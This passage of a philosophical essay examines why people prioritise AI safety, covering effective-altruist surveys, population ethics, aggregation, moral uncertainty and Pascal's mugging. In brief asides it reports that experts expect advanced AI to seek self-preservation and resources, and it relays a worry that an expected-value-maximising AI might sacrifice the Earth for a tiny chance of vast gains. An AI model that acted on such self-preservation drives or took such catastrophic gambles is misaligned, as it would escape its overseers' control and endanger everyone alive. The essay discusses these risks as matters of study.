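Yudkowsky's own reasons were mixed. He said that for people in his community "x-risk equals astronomical waste", which covers anything that stops humanity's descendants from colonising the galaxy. This affected which disasters he and Muehlhauser thought worth studying. Karnofsky drew a pie chart of climate change that was mostly global catastrophe, with a thin slice of existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky accepted the chart, but said that only the "little tiny segment" in which civilisation collapses and never recovers was an existential risk. All the catastrophes on the chart would matter to someone thinking only of living people, but Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that GiveWell was investigating risks that "knowably don't matter", given where most of the value lies.

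Yudkowsky hardly needed the calculation for AI itself. He gave AI "greater than 50 percent" of the probability and didn't consider it a tail risk, meaning an extreme but unlikely outcome. If he meant that disaster was more likely than not, concern for people then alive was reason enough to put AI first, as long as the work had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

He was also less of a total utilitarian than his critics tend to assume. He put the value of creating a life within a factor of ten of the value of saving one, but he often suspected that he was an average utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by how well people fare on average. He could imagine a good future in which the seven billion people alive when superintelligence arrived shared the galaxies among themselves.

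### Changing one belief at a time

Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky whether GiveWell would do anything differently if Karnofsky accepted Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome. Karnofsky said he would care less about relieving short-term suffering and be a little more confident about concentrating on AI and the far future, but he didn't expect a huge change. He thought people had improved the future mostly by doing obviously good things, and that the record of those who tried to foresee where it was all going was "really bad".

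Yudkowsky had earlier asked Karnofsky whether their different pictures of how AI would develop were enough to explain the whole disagreement. "I think it's possible," Karnofsky said. He considered advanced AI "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing", and later added that their disagreement about AI might be "a lot of the explanation".

Their disagreement went beyond AI. Karnofsky had agreed that they differed mainly about how much anyone can work out about the future, and he also doubted the moral premise. He compared the world to a beautiful painting and present suffering to dirt on it, which he very much wanted to clean off. Making the painting larger might also be good, but he suspected that beyond some size it would add hardly any more value.

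Karnofsky's later actions fit his answers. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told MIRI that he and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, often complained to each other about its strategy. Yet by 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, had made AI risk a priority. Its stated reasons for the change concerned AI and the research people could do on it, and it gave no new argument about the value of future people.

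The far future was always part of these discussions, though. GiveWell's (2013) interview with the researcher Carl Shulman about catastrophic risks covered the moral importance of future generations as well as the likelihood of the risks. When Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) continued their conversation by email, Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell had been "tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future because his views were so hard to convey. Beckstead, whose dissertation argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, went to work for Open Philanthropy. The calculation was probably one of several reasons that Open Philanthropy, which did more than any other funder to build the field, supported it.

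### Utilitarians who chose other causes

Surveys cover many more people, but most surveys are about effective altruists in general. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, analysed answers from 2,513 people who described themselves, however loosely, as effective altruists. Given a choice of four moral views, 80.7% identified with consequentialism, most of them with its utilitarian form. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that analyses the surveys, reports that 41% chose the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic and existential risk when asked in the same survey to pick one broad cause.

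If roughly the same people answered both questions, about half of the consequentialists must have picked another cause, such as global poverty or animal welfare, even if everyone in that 41% was a consequentialist. So believing that only consequences matter evidently doesn't lead people to AI safety on its own.

The wording of the moral question also matters. In *What do staff at CEA believe?*, a poll by the Centre for Effective Altruism of its own staff, only about a third called themselves "very consequentialist". Many others said they leaned that way when deciding what their projects should work on but took a more ordinary approach to daily life. A calculation about future lives would have its effect on the choice of projects, so these answers don't show that the calculation was unimportant to them.

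The movement's survey measures support for longtermism by asking whether the impact of people's actions on "the very long-term future" is the most important consideration in doing good. In the discussion below *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher who works on the survey reported that answers lean towards agreement but fall into two groups, one that tends to agree and one that tends to disagree. Those who agree also tend to give AI risk a higher priority.

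The survey that the post describes found less enthusiasm. Of about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, roughly 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and 45% disagreed. The researcher replied that in larger samples the most involved members rate AI risk especially highly. Both findings can be true, since someone may prioritize AI in her own work without wanting the whole movement to do so.

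### What a correlation can show

If longtermists are more likely to favour AI safety, their moral view may have led them to it, or they may have picked up both ideas from the same friends and websites. Some may also have taken a job in AI safety out of fear and adopted their colleagues' philosophy later. How the survey recruits respondents may exaggerate the link. According to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, nearly 23% of 2020 respondents came through 80,000 Hours, which had been telling its readers for years that AI risk was a top priority.

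In the 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and 54% of those, or about 23% of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. In a later *EA Survey*, 57.2% thought they would at least probably have joined if the movement had backed different causes, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would have stayed away. Many people, then, seem to have joined for the general idea and found their cause afterwards. Something they met in the movement persuaded them, but it could have been the number of future lives, the danger of AI, or the example of people they admired.

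Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that the field's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. A student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group learns about the value of the future and the danger of AI from the same book and the same people, so she may never have had to ask which of the two ideas convinced her. Her estimate of the danger may also depend on her ethics, because she will hear the best arguments for a high estimate from people who already think the stakes are astronomical.

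### What safety researchers told surveys

Evidence about safety researchers themselves is scarcer. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported on about 125 people who do technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They recruited respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. The survey measured moral outlook on scales for traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The researchers scored low on traditionalism, and lower on compassion and higher on liberty than the effective altruists in the companion survey.

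None of these scales measures utilitarianism, since people at either end of the compassion scale may or may not add up lives. The factual questions are more useful. Most of the researchers didn't expect human-level AI within five years, but they generally doubted that current research was on track to solve the problem before such AI arrived. Somebody who believes that has reason to worry about people alive today, whatever she thinks about the distant future. That may not be why she took the job, though, and a sample from those two websites will include many people who know Bostrom's argument well.

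*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Of these, 77% agreed that "technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks", and agreement was high in all three groups. Most participants hadn't heard of "instrumental convergence", safety researchers' term for the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things such as resources and their own survival. Yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation.

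Experts can evidently share some of the camp's worries without reading its literature. But the 77% agreed to a much weaker claim than Bostrom's conclusion. A catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and people can be concerned about a risk without ranking it above everything else.

### From the FTX fund to the 2023 statement

The calculation probably influenced funding most in 2021 and 2022. By then Karnofsky was writing about people whose choices might determine whether billions of stars are ever populated, though Singer (2021) notes that he drew no ethical conclusion from this beyond "seriousness about the enormous potential stakes". The fund that Sam Bankman-Fried backed and Beckstead ran went further. Its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It started from the value of the long-term future and treated work on AI as one of several ways to protect it.

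The best-known people to join the cause after the fund collapsed did so because they came to expect smarter-than-human AI sooner. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even longer, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio also shortened his forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, and he has spoken of his fears for his own children and grandson. Both have explained their worries without needing to estimate how many people the galaxy could hold.

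Both men, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released at the end of that month. Its single sentence calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention future generations, and it compares AI with dangers that governments already try to prevent to protect their own citizens. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise base their case on the claim that everyone alive would die.

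A public statement leaves out whatever might put signatories off, so some signatories may have been counting future lives even though the statement doesn't mention them. A researcher who thinks that 10²⁴ lives are at stake could sign the same sentence as one who is afraid for her daughter. Only the first would have to reconsider if it turned out that people lose nothing by never existing.

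## Whether possible people count and small claims add up

A researcher who puts AI safety first because 10²⁴ lives are at stake relies on two moral assumptions. The first is that it is good for happy people to come into existence. The second is that tiny improvements in the prospects of a vast number of people can together outweigh saving someone who will otherwise certainly die. Philosophers have disputed both since the 1970s, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

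### Adding happy people

The Oxford philosopher John Broome gave one of the best arguments for counting possible people. Suppose a couple could have a daughter whose well-being would be 50 on some scale, or 80 if she had better medical care. Many people feel that having her is neither better nor worse than not having her, whichever life she would lead. But if the worlds with her at 50 and at 80 are each exactly as good as the world without her, they must be as good as each other. They aren't, because she is better off at 80. At most one level of well-being can be neutral, so a life above that level makes the world better. Total utilitarians put the neutral level at zero, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

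Someone who wants to keep the feeling that the daughter's existence is neutral can say that worlds with and without her can't be compared, rather than that they are equally good. Broome objects that if having her also gave a neighbour permanent headaches, the result would no longer be clearly worse than not having her, even though the headaches are bad and her existence was supposed to be neutral.

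The total view has a notorious cost of its own, which Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons*. He compared two worlds like these:

| | Number of people | Well-being of each | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion |
| World Z | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion |

Everyone in World A has a wonderful life, while lives in World Z are barely worth living. Total utilitarians have to say that Z is better if it has enough people, no matter how many people live in A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

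The Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid even for people who don't add up well-being. World A has 10 billion people at 80. Adding another 10 billion people at 40, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. Moving all 20 billion people to 65 then raises the total and removes the inequality, which seems to be an improvement. So 20 billion people at 65 are apparently no worse than 10 billion at 80, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to a world like Z. Someone who ranks worlds by average well-being can reject the first step, because it lowers the average from 80 to 60. But she must then accept that adding people in very slightly less agony improves a world where everyone is in agony.

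The repugnant conclusion is a stronger objection to the total view than to the astronomical-stakes argument. Suppose the value of each life is its well-being minus 10, so that lives below 10 subtract value. World A then scores 700 billion and World Z scores minus 9 trillion, but extinction still loses an astronomical amount of value if future lives would be as good as those in World A. However, this view implies that creating someone with a well-being of 5, who is glad to be alive, makes the world worse.

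### Making people happy

The person-affecting view that Jan Narveson defended in 1973 favours making people happier but is neutral about creating more happy people. Greaves and MacAskill accept that, on a view in this spirit, premature extinction is "at worst neutral", apart from its effects on the people who die.

Parfit also found the main difficulty for this view, the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman is taking a medicine for two months, and any child she conceives during that time will have a painful condition but a life worth living. If she waits, she will have a different, healthy child. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child can't complain of being worse off, because the alternative for that child was never to exist.

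It affects public policy too. An energy policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two almost everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed without it. If the policy ruins the climate, its victims can't say that it made them worse off. This complicates the claim that future people in Bangladesh will be able to accuse earlier generations of injustice. Their complaint may need another basis, such as a right that the polluters violated.

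Greaves and MacAskill distinguish two person-affecting responses. On the "narrow" view, outcomes that contain different people are incomparable, which they consider implausible because of cases like the woman's. On the "wide" view, we match each person in the smaller population with a counterpart in the larger one and compare their well-being. The healthy child would be better off than the child with the condition, so on this view the woman should wait.

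The wide view distinguishes between two AI catastrophes that the total view treats alike. If a superintelligence kills everyone and leaves a dead planet, the people who would have lived later have no counterparts, so on the wide view their absence isn't a loss. If it instead fills the galaxy with a trillion conscious workers at a well-being of 10, when a better system would have led to a trillion beings at 50, each worker has a counterpart who would have been 40 points better off, and that difference is a loss. On the wide view, the astronomical numbers therefore matter only if an AI catastrophe would leave a populous future behind.

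### Miserable lives and happy ones

Most people think a couple has a strong reason not to have a child who would live in constant agony, but no comparable reason to have a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. Total utilitarians reject the second judgement. People with a person-affecting view have trouble explaining the first, because if existing can't be better for the happy child than never existing, it is unclear how it can be worse for the miserable one. A common answer is that the miserable child would have a complaint if she were born, while a happy child who is never born can't have one.

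The asymmetry can imply, alarmingly, that extinction would be good. Suppose 10¹⁴ people would live in the future and one in a thousand, or 100 billion, would be miserable. If happy lives count for nothing, only the miserable ones matter, and extinction would prevent them all. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a person-affecting or asymmetric view might judge extinction to be good. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by holding that happy lives can compensate for miserable ones, even though they give no reason in themselves to create anyone.

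Torres sorts theories of extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. The total view is a further-loss view because it counts a loss beyond the deaths. The table below shows the expected effect of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million under several theories, assuming eight billion people are alive now and 10¹⁴ would live later.

| Theory | Living people saved | Further effect that counts |
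|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8,000 | 100 million more happy lives |
| Person-affecting view | 8,000 | None |
| Asymmetry, with no compensation | 8,000 | 100,000 more miserable lives |
| Humanity is valuable in itself | 8,000 | A one-in-a-million better chance that humanity survives |

### Reasons to keep humanity going

The last row covers philosophers who think extinction would be a special loss but don't measure it in lives. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

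Johann Frick, whose view Fanciullo discusses, argues that we have reason to prevent extinction because humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are, and the right response to such things is to want them to survive. This reason doesn't grow in proportion to the number of future people, just as someone who loves a painting wants to preserve it but doesn't want a trillion copies. On Frick's view, extinction therefore matters for more than the deaths involved, but the view provides no figure to compare with the benefits of bednets.

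Samuel Scheffler looks for the loss from extinction in the lives of people who already exist. In lectures published in 2013, he asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thought that many of their activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. If so, people rely on strangers who aren't born yet to give their lives meaning, and even someone who cares only about the living has a further reason to prevent extinction. But this reason only requires humanity to outlast people alive today by a good while, which could be much less than a billion years.

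Handfield agrees that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He is reasonably confident that impartial reasons will eventually favor hastening its extinction.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, destroy civilisation and rational life, cause suffering and death, and traumatise the people who saw it coming. She argues that, on a contractualist view, only the suffering, deaths and trauma count, because only these happen to people who can object.

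### One claim at a time

Contractualists following T. M. Scanlon think an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that only individuals can object, so objections must be compared one person at a time. In his best-known example, equipment in a television station has fallen on a technician called Jones and is giving him painful shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones is suffering, so the station should rescue him even if a billion people are watching. The same reasoning favours the dust specks over the torture in Yudkowsky's puzzle.

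*Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno 2022) traces the modern dispute to John Taurek, who questioned in the 1970s whether numbers should count at all. Opponents of aggregation often appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea behind the objection that specks in different people's eyes never combine into a larger pain. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* (Chappell 2025) uses the same idea to defend aggregation. It argues that if each person matters independently, torturing five people to death is five times as bad as doing it to one, and anyone who denies this fails to count four of them.

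Many philosophers take a position in between. They would save ten people from losing the use of their arms and legs rather than save one person from death, but they wouldn't let someone die to prevent headaches, however many. On their view, smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison.

### Curran's argument

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that anyone who resists aggregation in either of these ways has good reason to resist longtermism. In her example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can pay either for the treatment of ten patients or for AI security research. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. It saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

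Each patient gains almost a whole life from the treatment, while each citizen's risk of death falls by one in two million. If Arthur compares people one at a time, every patient has a far stronger claim than any citizen.

Perhaps Arthur should consider who will actually die instead of each person's chances beforehand. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran, 2022) illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is ill and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. Five healthy people could instead take one each as a vaccine. Without it, exactly one of them will catch the disease, but nobody knows who. Beforehand, Bernard's claim is the strongest, because each of the others has only a one-in-five chance of falling ill. But one of the five will die without the vaccine, and that person's claim is as strong as Bernard's.

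This doesn't help the citizens, because their risks aren't independent. The catastrophe kills either all 100 million or nobody, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50 people. Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save no one. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death but reduces each to one two-millionth of its full strength.

People who allow some aggregation must still decide whether such weak claims are serious enough to add up. Curran thinks they aren't. A man who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road should cross it, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If that risk is no excuse for leaving one child to die, she argues, claims based on tiny risks can't count against the patients' claims.

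Curran's argument applies even if future people have the same kind of claim as people alive today. It also threatens the case for AI safety based on people alive now. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% and spending $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, each living person's chance of survival rises by one in 2,000. A treaty that removed the whole risk would give each of them a claim a hundred times as strong, which might well be serious enough to count. The argument therefore applies most strongly to donors who can reduce the risk only slightly.

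### What the argument would also forbid

The usual reply is that this reasoning would forbid ordinary precautions. Suppose a flood barrier would reduce by one in 10,000 the chance of a flood that kills all one million residents of a city. The barrier would save 100 lives in expectation. But if the same money could save one hospital patient for certain, this reasoning would favor the patient, whose claim is far stronger than any single resident's.

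Malaria medicine raises the same problem, because by GiveWell's estimate it saves only about one in every 500 children treated. Considering who will actually die solves it here. The children's risks are mostly independent, so a donor who pays to treat 50,000 children can be practically certain of saving some of them. A donor to the flood barrier or AI safety can't be that certain of saving anyone.

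One response is to decide whether a claim is serious enough before discounting it for improbability. Death is always serious, so all 100 million citizens' claims would count. Curran objects that this would ban a flight path that saves huge numbers of passengers time, because it exposes a lone islander to a minute risk of being killed by a falling plane.

Curran accepts that her argument very plausibly rules out many present-day practices, including work to reduce the risk of natural disasters. She still thinks a plausible theory must allow such work, and must also forbid letting one person die to spare any number of people a delay. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both. Her argument is therefore a weak basis for telling donors not to fund AI safety, since few people would accept the same prohibition on funding flood barriers. It is a stronger objection to the claim that donors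 are obliged to fund AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill derive that obligation from how much better the effects would be, but someone who compares claims one at a time can agree that the effects are better and deny that this determines what a donor must do.

### What people think about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then chose whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers classed those who chose the latter as finding extinction uniquely bad.

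Some participants read a different version. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as a utopia. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
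| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people didn't find extinction uniquely bad without prompting, and a reminder about the future changed many answers. A clear majority found it uniquely bad only when told the future would be a utopia. The researchers also recruited 71 people whose top cause was reducing existential risk. On the basic question, 86% of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad, but that group had only 28 people.

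The American and student samples in the same project replicated the British result. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed Americans and Chinese people but didn't repeat the three-way comparison. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said extinction within a century would be bad. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

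The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then taught some Americans to calculate expected value in a 10- to 15-minute course. The course did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues, and their median estimate of its probability was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

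These results don't show who is right about possible people. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people overlook the long term and might agree with Parfit if they reflected more. Their evidence is that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But participants who are reminded about the long-term future may also infer which answer the researchers want. And someone who calls the loss of a utopia uniquely bad may be thinking of human knowledge and culture, which the utopia version mentioned, rather than the number of happy lives. In an earlier survey by the same team, 183 Americans rated on a seven-point scale whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average was 4.45, close to the midpoint of 4.

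### Acting without knowing which view is right

A donor who can't decide between these theories might weigh each by how likely she thinks it is to be true. Suppose she gives the total view a 1% chance and a person-affecting view 99%. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is worth a billion lives on the total view if the future holds 10¹⁴ people. One per cent of that is 10 million lives, 40 times as many as the same money would save through bednets. Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that this method favours the total view, or a similar one, when populations are large, even for people who think that view is probably false.

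The donor could give the total view much less than 1% credence and still favor preventing a catastrophe over buying bednets. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening, spending the money on prevention also saves 80,000 living people in expectation, while bednets would save 250,000. Future lives, weighted by the donor's credence in the total view, only have to make up the difference of 170,000, so a credence of about one in 6,000 is enough. With 10²⁴ future lives, one in 60 trillion is enough.

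Critics object that the theory that assigns the largest values then determines the choice, almost regardless of the arguments for it. Someone could propose a theory on which each miserable life is as bad as a million deaths. If one future person in a thousand is miserable, that theory would outweigh the total view even if the donor thought it a hundred times less likely. She would then have to stop trying to prevent extinction.

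The calculation also assumes that a life is worth the same amount on every theory, although the theories share no scale. Contractualists don't assign outcomes a total value, so it is unclear what number could represent their objection. One alternative, following whichever theory seems most likely, ignores the stakes, which can't be irrelevant. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance that an act is gravely wrong and a 60% chance that it is merely convenient should probably not do it.

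Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain. If a donor has 10% credence in the total view, its delegates might secure about a tenth of the donor's budget to spend on preventing extinction, whether the future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10²⁴.

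## Whether tiny probabilities of vast outcomes should decide

Bargaining between moral theories can keep a theory that a donor barely believes from determining how she spends her whole budget. But a donor who is certain of the total view faces a similar problem when a project is very unlikely to succeed. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, a project with one chance in 10²⁰ of saving them saves 10,000 lives in expectation. Its expected value is higher than that of a project certain to save 9,000 children, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. This can happen with any probability above zero if enough lives are at stake. A chance a million times lower gives the same expected value when there are a million times as many lives to save.

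### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal’s Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. That number is far larger even than the 3^^^3 people in the dust-speck puzzle. Most people would refuse, but someone who goes by expected value can do so only if the chance that the threat is real is roughly 1 in 3^^^^3 or less. Yudkowsky saw no good reason to think it was that small. A standard way of assigning probabilities favours hypotheses with short descriptions, and "3^^^^3" takes only a few symbols to write, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

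Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger can and will do this. The expected value of the offer is therefore 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 100 happy days, and Pascal would give up only one. He can't find a mistake in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

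One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Pascal uses it when the mugger offers him 20,000 livres, because he doubts that the man has so much money. But this reply defeats the mugger only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Some of Yudkowsky's readers argued that paying might just as easily cause the deaths, so the two possibilities cancel out. Others answered that people carry out their threats slightly more often than they do the opposite, and that even a tiny difference is overwhelming when multiplied by 3^^^^3.

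Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than pay the mugger, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He also worried that, while a person would laugh at the mugger, an AI built to multiply probabilities by stakes might sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people.

### The devil's tickets

Giving up expected value doesn't remove the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he keeps offering further exchanges. Each one multiplies the prize by ten and her chance of winning by 0.999, so after *n* exchanges her chance is 0.999ⁿ.

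| Swaps | Chance of winning | Years of happy life if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| About 6,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ |
| 50,000 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Every swap looks like an excellent deal. But after about 6,900 of them she has given up a certain year for a 99.9% chance of dying at once. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about such choices must do one of three things:

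- It can accept fanaticism, which means preferring any tiny chance of a large enough gain to a certain moderate gain. The woman should then make every swap. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- It can be timid. At some point the woman may refuse to lower her chance very slightly, however much bigger the prize would be.
- It can deny that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. She can then prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last.

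Someone who takes the third option has a reason to make all the swaps, pay the devil to return her first ticket to her, and start again. Beckstead and Thomas focus on the other two options.

The most natural timid view is that value has an upper limit, as some of Yudkowsky's readers held for the badness of dust specks. Suppose ten billion years of happy life come very close to the limit, and the woman must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her those years if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ years for heads but adds one second to the misery for tails. On this view she should choose the first, because the extra years are worth less than avoiding one second of misery. A limit on the value of the whole world has even stranger results. If flourishing civilisations in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit,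 greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would hardly matter.

Timidity is hard to defend even without a limit on value. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. A timid person might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. An engineer then adjusts the machine so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people the other time. This is clearly an improvement. She keeps making similar adjustments, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody, which is a gamble the timid person refused to accept in place of the original machine.

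### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, thinks these drawbacks are too serious and accepts the first option. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that are certain to save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson concludes that the research is better, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

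He knows that this sounds absurd but doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. These mistakes are a reason to distrust the feeling that tiny chances don't count, but they don't show that a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ should count.

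Wilkinson's other arguments are about consistency. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, but that a large enough prize at those odds is better than saving one life for certain. If we multiply both the prize and the one life by 1,000, she no longer prefers the gamble, even though the odds are the same. She can avoid this by saying that no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest certain benefit. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an enormous prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

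His most surprising argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation historians know little about. Suppose someone doesn't think that a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous gain is better than saving one life. She also doesn't know how much good the Indus civilisation contained, and on the total view the past is part of the value of the world. Saving one life raises that value to a given level only if the past left it less than one life short. If her uncertainty about the past is wide enough, this is less likely than the long shot making up the shortfall. The long shot then gives her a better chance of reaching every level of value, so it must be the better option. Yet she knows that if she learned by excavating exactly how good the past was, she would no longer think the long shot better, whatever she had found.

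Wilkinson finds this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism. But the argument requires extremely wide uncertainty, and he accepts that people may know enough about the past to rule out uncertainty that wide.

The main difficulty for fanaticism is infinity. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain must also prefer the same chance of an infinite one. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible, so in practice a fanatic should devote herself to slightly raising the probability of achieving it. This weakens the astronomical-stakes argument as well as the case for bednets, because 10²⁴ lives is still a finite number. A fanatic would fund AI safety only if it offered a better chance of infinite value than positronium research or religion.

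### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the opposite policy of treating very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested in 1714. As Wilkinson explains, Monton was answering the common argument that maximising expected value produces good results in the long run, because someone who takes the same bet often enough will probably get an average result close to its expected value. But people live only once, and too briefly to take enough bets when the chance of winning is tiny. A person who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every day for 80 years would make about 29,000 gambles and have roughly one chance in 34 million of ever winning.

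Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time if they considered a long series of choices together. This is persuasive for ordinary risks, but much less so for gambles that almost nobody will win in their lifetime. Wilkinson replies that Monton's argument suits a person's decisions about her own life better than moral decisions. How well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

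Monton's main difficulty is saying exactly which probabilities people should ignore. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a minute probability, so a person who ignores every unlikely outcome might ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes, except to break ties. But the repaired rule still implies that creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the policy leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

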